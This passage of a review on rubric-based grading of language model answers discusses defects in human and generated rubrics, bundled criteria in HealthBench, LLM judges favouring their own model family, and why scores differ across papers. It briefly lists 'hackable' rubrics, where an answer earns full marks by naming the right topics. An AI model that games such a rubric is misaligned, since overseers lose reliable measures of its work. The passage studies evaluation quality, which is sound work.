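### Defects in human and generated rubrics

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, looked for faults in the rubrics themselves. Three annotators read rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three generated, and revised a list of defects until they found no new ones. The final list has eight. The table shows the share of rubrics with each defect, with examples for the van question:

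| Defect | Example | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "Gives sensible advice" | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Not atomic | "Covers tax, mileage and resale value" | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | "States the correct tax deduction", without giving the amount | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | "Recommends buying" | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | Nothing on the cost of ending the lease early | 47.4% | 36.7% |
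| Redundant | Two criteria on the mileage limit | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | Good and bad answers get nearly the same score | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | An answer gets full marks by naming the right topics | 0.0% | 13.3% |

Generated rubrics are vaguer and more often combine several requirements in one criterion, while human writers more often demand something wrong or unnecessary. RubricBench, however, found more rigidity in generated rubrics, with 12.8% of their criteria rated extremely rigid against 7.7% of human ones. The percentages in *RIFT* appear to come from only 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, and annotators agreed least on the label "misaligned or rigid".

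Rubrics that led a judge to disagree with human preferences had slightly more defects on average than the others (3.66 versus 3.15).

Criteria written by physicians can have these defects too. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied the list to the 1,135 physician-written criteria in HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of them as misaligned or rigid and 29.6% as not atomic. These rates depend heavily on which model is used to find the defects. Across five models, the share of criteria flagged as not atomic ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of rubrics flagged as low signal ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%.

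Dixit and Hosseini tested whether one of the defects, bundled criteria, matters in practice by splitting those criteria and regrading the same responses. Suppose a criterion about vans gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of tax, mileage and resale value. An answer that mentions only tax gets all 6 points. If each topic becomes a separate criterion worth 2 points, the same answer gets 2. If the original criterion instead requires all three topics, splitting it raises the answer's score from 0 to 2.

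On HealthBench Professional, splitting every bundled criterion lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. Bundling can therefore distort a published score without affecting a comparison between models. It may also be intentional, since the physician may have meant that any one of the items was enough.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Comparisons between rubrics can also go wrong if the judge prefers responses from its own model family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this for twelve judges with

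ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes) ÷ (the same share for unrelated models)

A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failed outputs and 4% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge doesn't favour its own outputs, even if it is lenient with all models.

Objective criteria do not remove the bias. On LiveCodeBench, where software tests decide whether code is correct, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although 97% of its verdicts were right. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when judging it. On IFEval's formatting instructions, however, most ratios were close to 1.

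HealthBench has no objective answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. Six of the twelve judges favoured their own responses, four graded their own more harshly, and two showed no clear difference. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54, and overrated itself by about 4 points. The largest distortion for any model was about 10 points. On IFEval, a vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

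The evidence from newer models is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from clinicians and ranked all the answers with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. This bias appeared with and without a rubric, but the rubric had only five broad headings, such as accuracy and completeness, and the rankings did not have to follow the rubric scores.

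*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias in a smaller comparison. GPT-5.6 Luna scored its own answers 0.874 on average and Claude Sonnet 5's 0.886. Sonnet 5 scored Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. The comparison included only one model from each family, so it can't rule out the bias elsewhere.

All three studies concern responses. It is less clear whether judges favour rubrics from their own model family. GER-Eval comes closest to testing this. Its models were no more consistent with their own rubrics than with human-written ones, but measuring consistency would not detect a rubric that rewards the style of the model that wrote it.

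Self-preference could make generated rubrics look better in Rubricon's comparison. GPT-5 mini applied both the generated and the expert rubrics, and two of the eight responses came from GPT-5.2. If GPT-5 mini favoured those two responses, they would move up in both rankings, which would raise the correlation between the rankings.

### Why the results do not form one ranking

Published scores for rubric-generation methods can't always be compared across papers, because the same name can refer to different systems. In *RubricBench*, OpenRubrics is a prompt for large general models, and it produced some of the best results among generated rubrics. In Rubricon's comparison, OpenRubrics is a trained 8-billion-parameter generator that came last on average agreement with expert rankings.

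The choice of judge can affect scores more than the choice of method. When three judges scored the same answers from the policy trained with Rubricon's rubrics, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave them 0.739, GPT-5 mini 0.675 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.571. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about five times Rubricon's lead over RRD. Comparing scores from different papers therefore makes little sense unless the papers used the same judge.

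The kind of rubric that scores well also differs between test sets. Rubrics do better on RubricBench if they catch an unstated requirement, and on the HealthBench expert rankings if they cover many medical details. The trained OpenRubrics generator scores within about 2 points of Rubricon on RubricBench, but its correlation with the HealthBench rankings is less than a third of Rubricon's.

RRD's gains over plain prompting were much larger in its own paper than in two papers that propose competing methods. Rubricon's comparison leaves out Chasing the Tail and RubricArmor, so it can't show that Rubricon is better than either.
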